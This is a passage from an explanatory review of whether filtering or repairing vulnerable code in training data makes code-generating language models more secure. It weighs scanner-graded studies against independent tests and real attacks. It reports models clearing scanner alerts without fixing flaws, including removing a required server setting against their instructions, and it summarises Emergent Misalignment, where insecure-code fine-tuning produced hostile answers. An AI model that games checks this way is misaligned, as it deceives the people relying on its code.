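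The filtering experiment by Xia and Alalfi adds very little evidence because most of the output was unusable. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on a set of functions from GitHub, and another copy on the same set without the 6% that Bandit had flagged. They then gave both copies five programming tasks that often lead to vulnerable code. When asked to run a command, for example, both copies repeated the same few lines dozens of times and never ran anything.

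The copies differed in security on only one task, checking whether a user exists in a database. The copy trained on everything inserted the username into the query text, while the copy trained on filtered code used a placeholder. A filter should have this effect, but the second copy also repeated its condition on the username over and over, and the query would not have run. Both copies wrote safe code for loading data from a file.

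### The same scanner cleaned the data and graded the output

Improta and colleagues removed the functions that Semgrep flagged from the training data, then counted how many it flagged in the model's output. Their experiment shows that a model trained on code that passes Semgrep writes more code that passes Semgrep. Vulnerabilities that Semgrep can't detect stayed in the training data and were not counted when the model reproduced them.

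Suppose a model writes 1,000 vulnerable functions before filtering, and the scanner's recall is 54%, as Semgrep's was on AI-written Python samples. The scanner flags 540 of the vulnerable functions and misses 460. If filtering reduces the flagged ones by 45%, 297 remain. The true improvement then depends on the flaws that the scanner misses:

- If filtering reduces them by 45% too, the total falls by 45%.
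- If filtering has no effect on them, the total falls to 757, or by 24%.
- If the model replaces some flagged flaws with flaws that the scanner misses, the total falls by less than 24%.

In the second case, the scanner's recall on the model's output also drops, from 54% to 39%. Users who check the model's code with the same scanner would catch a smaller share of its vulnerabilities.

Improta and colleagues checked 400 randomly chosen alerts by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, so false alarms are unlikely to explain their result. The check didn't measure how many vulnerabilities Semgrep missed, because it covered only code that Semgrep had flagged.

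The most striking figure for cleaned training data has the same problem. In *Announcing SonarSweep*, Shaukat, Sonar's chief executive, reports that models fine-tuned on data processed by the company's service wrote code with up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities and up to 42% fewer bugs. Sonar tested models of very different sizes, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, on 4,442 Java tasks, and graded the code with its own analysis.

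This is a vendor's claim about a product it sells, and "up to" means 67% was the best result. Shaukat doesn't give an average or results for each model. Because the service repairs code as well as deleting it, the figure doesn't show what deletion alone would achieve.

### Scanner alerts can fall without better security

An independent test of the output would avoid the circularity. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) provide the closest published evidence in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They used scanners to guide models during code generation rather than to filter training data, and then measured security separately.

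Lunghi and colleagues tested a method they call steering, in which Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue. They compared steering with several other methods, including some in which the model repairs a finished program, on three open models and three sets of Python tasks.

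One set, RiskyPy, has 73 tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions. An AI judge decided whether each program worked and whether it was secure. The table shows the results for steering on this set.

| Model | Working programs without alerts | Working programs judged secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
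| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

Steering greatly improved all three models when they were judged by alerts. In an independent evaluation, however, it helped one model moderately and may have slightly harmed the other two, partly because they often broke the program when they tried to fix it. Results were similar for the other scanner-guided methods. Lunghi and colleagues compared guided and unguided models in 12 cases, using four of these methods. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share of secure working programs rose significantly in only two.

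The judge is imperfect. Two software engineers who independently labeled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, and the judge agreed with each of them on 36 or 37. Small differences in the last column therefore mean little. The gap between the two columns is much harder to attribute to the judge's errors, since DeepSeek's gain was 47 points by one measure and 12 by the other.

Lunghi and colleagues also recorded what happened each time a Semgrep rule interrupted a program. When the alert was gone and the program worked, they called the case "solved" if the program was secure and "silenced" if it was still insecure. Of the 780 cases across all three sets of tasks, 80 were solved and 57 were silenced. DeepSeek had 64 solved cases and 28 silenced ones, while the two Qwen models together had 16 solved and 29 silenced. In most of the other cases, the alert remained or the program had been secure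 to begin with.

In some silenced cases, the model may have properly fixed the flagged line while an unrelated vulnerability remained elsewhere in the program. The 57 cases are therefore an upper limit on how often the flagged flaw survived in a form that the rule no longer matched.

SecEvalPlus, another set of tasks, includes security tests that run each program and check how it behaves. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one of these tests, depending on the model. The scanners Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that failed. A model could therefore eliminate every alert on these tasks and still write code that is almost as insecure as before.

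Filtering training data puts less direct pressure on a model to avoid alerts than steering does. The model gets no alerts as feedback, and no software rewrites its code to clear them. The gap between alerts and security may therefore be smaller with filtering. Still, these results show that a large drop in alerts is poor evidence of a similar drop in vulnerabilities.

### Testing generated programs with real attacks

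Each task in BaxBench, the third set, is to write the server side of a web application. The testers run the program in an isolated environment, check that it does its job, and then try to exploit it. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, whatever any scanner reports. The resulting percentages are lower bounds on the share of vulnerable programs, because a program that withstands these attacks might still be vulnerable to others.

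Without any guidance, at least one attack succeeded against 41% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working applications and 61% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Many applications did not work, so DeepSeek produced a working application that withstood every attack for only 38.9% of the 84 tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B for 10.3%.

Scanner alerts would have been almost useless for finding the exploitable applications. Semgrep and Bandit flagged 32% of those from DeepSeek. Among the working DeepSeek applications they flagged, 39% were exploitable, slightly below the 41% rate for all working applications.

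Attack results can also mislead if testers ignore whether the program works. With steering, attacks succeeded against 22.2% of DeepSeek's applications, down from 32.1%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. Each task requires the server to accept connections from outside its isolated environment, and Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. In 79 of 83 cases the models removed the setting, even though their instructions told them to put the task first. Attacks then failed because they could not reach the server. The share of applications that both worked and withstood every attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

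These results show that recent open models still write exploitable code, but not whether filtering would help, because the models' developers have not published the training data. A proper test would be to train two models, one on filtered code and one on unfiltered code, and then attack the programs each writes.

Telling a model to write secure code helps only somewhat. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study based on formal verification, gave five models 50 programming tasks, with and without instructions to follow good security practice. With the instructions, the average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Authentication and cryptography improved a little, but errors in allocating memory hardly changed. The study attributes this to patterns learned in training, which is plausible but untested, because only the instructions were varied. The models included GPT-4o and Claude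 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

Newer models also write vulnerable code. In *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of frontier models' code was vulnerable even when the instructions asked for secure code and included guidelines from static analysis. Automatically optimized instructions cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%. The 13% and the 60.8% come from different tasks, so they don't measure progress between the two groups of models.

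### Do models copy flaws in proportion to their frequency?

Training a model on more vulnerable code leads it to write more vulnerable code, but not in direct proportion. A filter that removes half the vulnerable examples therefore won't necessarily halve the vulnerabilities in the output.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment, summarized by Improta and colleagues, in which Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of fewer than 700 functions and deliberately varied the share that was vulnerable. As that share rose, the models wrote more vulnerable code, and the rate in their output grew faster than the rate in the training set. Removing vulnerable examples might therefore help more than proportionally. But each example has far more influence in a set of 700 functions than in one of millions, so the result may not hold for a large corpus.

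*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on a real corpus. The researchers took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, along with programmers' later corrections. Most of the bugs were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong number or a call to the wrong function, and not necessarily vulnerabilities. The researchers searched The Stack v2 for either the buggy or the corrected version of each line, together with the surrounding code.

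| Found in the training data | Bugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% |
| Only the corrected version | 2,335 | 14% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% |
| Only the buggy version | 1,109 | 7% |

The researchers then gave the models the code that came before each bug and had them continue it five times. All the models were trained on The Stack v2, and some were also trained on other data.

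Models were more likely to write a bug if it was in their training data. They reproduced the buggy line most often when the data contained only that version, and least often when it contained neither. But training on only the corrected version barely increased how often they wrote the correction. In all four groups, the models wrote the buggy line more often than the corrected one, even though corrected lines were more common in the training data and copying in proportion to frequency would have favoured them.

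It also can't explain why models wrote bugs that the search had not found in the training data. The search could have missed bugs in slightly different code, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest another explanation. On every line in the test, a programmer made a mistake that looked natural enough to get past testing and perhaps review. A model that predicts what a programmer would write next may make the same mistake for the same reason.

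The models seem to have some information about which version is right. When the two versions were compared by their least probable piece of code, the correction scored higher in 77% to 79% of cases, even when the model had seen only the bug. By average probability, though, the version the model had seen scored higher in about 60% of cases. The exception was SmolLM3, the smallest model outside the StarCoder2 family, which favored neither version when it had seen only the correction. StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved very similarly, so greater size did not remove the problem within that range.

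Earlier studies also found that models repeat known bugs. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues report that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote the known buggy version of a line up to twice as often as the known correct one (*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, 2023). Guo, Ye and colleagues tested seven models on 546 known bugs in Java projects (*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, 2025). On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original ones, and the figure for GPT-4o was 83%.

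A model may write the same bug as a programmer without having copied it. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a programmer needed to read the outlines of two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but read `p1` twice. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have reproduced the line from its training data, or it may have repeated the code just above without changing the name, as the programmer probably did. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contained the line.

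Showing a model one vulnerable example in its instructions has little effect on the code it writes. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, used 200 vulnerable functions covering 75 CWEs. It compared the code that models wrote after seeing the vulnerable version of a function with the code written after seeing the repaired version. Across six models, the vulnerable version increased the rate of vulnerabilities by 1.0% to 5.5%, which could be due to chance. This suggests that a stray vulnerable example in a project does little harm to the code a model writes there. Training is different because it changes the model itself and can present the same habit thousands of times.

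These findings mean that the residual rate of a filtered corpus does not predict the vulnerability rate of a model trained on it. Lowering the residual rate should reduce flaws that the model learns from the corpus, but it will do less to prevent mistakes that programmers and models both make easily.

### Can a small residue of insecure code cause wider misbehaviour?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave some hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A small residue of vulnerable code may not have the same effect, because nearly all of the code in that fine-tuning set was insecure, whereas vulnerable functions made up about 1% of the filtered corpus in the earlier worked example. The effect also disappeared when the users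 in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. When researchers at OpenAI later fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad answers, the effect appeared only when a substantial share of the answers were bad, and the threshold varied by subject. But these researchers fine-tuned finished models, so their results don't establish a safe level of vulnerable code for the original training data.

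### Keeping vulnerable code with a label or a fix

Some researchers keep vulnerable code and train the model to prefer a repaired version of it. Filtering only removes examples, while pairing a vulnerable function with its repaired version shows the model what to change. This is especially useful when the flaw is a missing check, because the repaired function contains the check.

SafeCoder, a method from 2024, takes pairs of vulnerable and fixed code from security fixes on GitHub and mixes them with ordinary programming examples. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeCoder's developers got only 465 pairs from 145 million commits. Such pairs are scarce partly because programmers correct many insecure drafts before they commit any code, so the drafts never become public.

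ProSec, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, has models produce the pairs:

1. A general-purpose model invents programming tasks that invite a particular weakness, such as a web page that displays text typed by a visitor.
2. The model in training attempts each task, and a scanner picks out the vulnerable answers.
3. The same model receives a description of the flaw and rewrites the code. The scanner checks that the alert is gone.
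4. Further training makes the repaired version more likely and the vulnerable version less likely.

On a standard set of security tasks, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, originally wrote vulnerable code 50.6% of the time. Training on SafeCoder's pairs reduced this to 44.7%, and training on ProSec's reduced it to 33.5%. For Meta's CodeLlama-7B, the rate fell from 52.0% to 40.3% with SafeCoder's pairs and to 26.0% with ProSec's. Training on ProSec's pairs didn't make either model worse at general programming. ProSec's advantage came partly from having more pairs, but its pairs still did better in a test with equal numbers of each.

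A model trained on pairs might learn to sanitize all text, even in a program that only prints it on the user's own screen. Xu and colleagues therefore added examples in which the plain answer to an ordinary task is the preferred one. When they included too few of these, the model produced a smaller share of vulnerable code (about 6%) than when they included three times as many, but its score on programming tasks was 15% instead of 42%.

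Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, had GPT-4o write almost 10,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code covering 431 CWEs, each with an explanation of the flaw and the fix. The two versions are often nearly identical, so the researchers concentrated the training on the parts that differ. They also trained the model to explain the likely security problems before it writes code. Their methods reduced security issues by 19% to 40% on four sets of tasks and improved general programming by 3% to 10%.

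The "secure" half of a pair can still be vulnerable. Scanners found problems in 37.4% of GPT-4o's "secure" examples. After GPT-4o revised the code once in response to the alerts, 12.7% still had problems. Three rounds of revision lowered this to 9.4%, but the code became so overcomplicated that models trained on it got worse at programming. Saqib and colleagues therefore used the version with one revision.

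Training on pairs doesn't solve the problem of circular testing either. Xu and colleagues used a scanner both to choose the pairs and to grade the results. Saqib and colleagues used CodeQL and Bandit to revise their examples, and they measure security with such tools. The percentages in both studies may therefore overstate the gains, as may those reported for filters. No published study compares either method with a filtered pretraining corpus under real attacks.

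A developer could combine the approaches by filtering the large corpus and then training the model on a smaller set of pairs. Labeling the whole corpus with a scanner instead of filtering it would be riskier, because the scanner would label code as secure whenever it missed the vulnerabilities in it, and the model would learn to write that code when a user asks for secure code.
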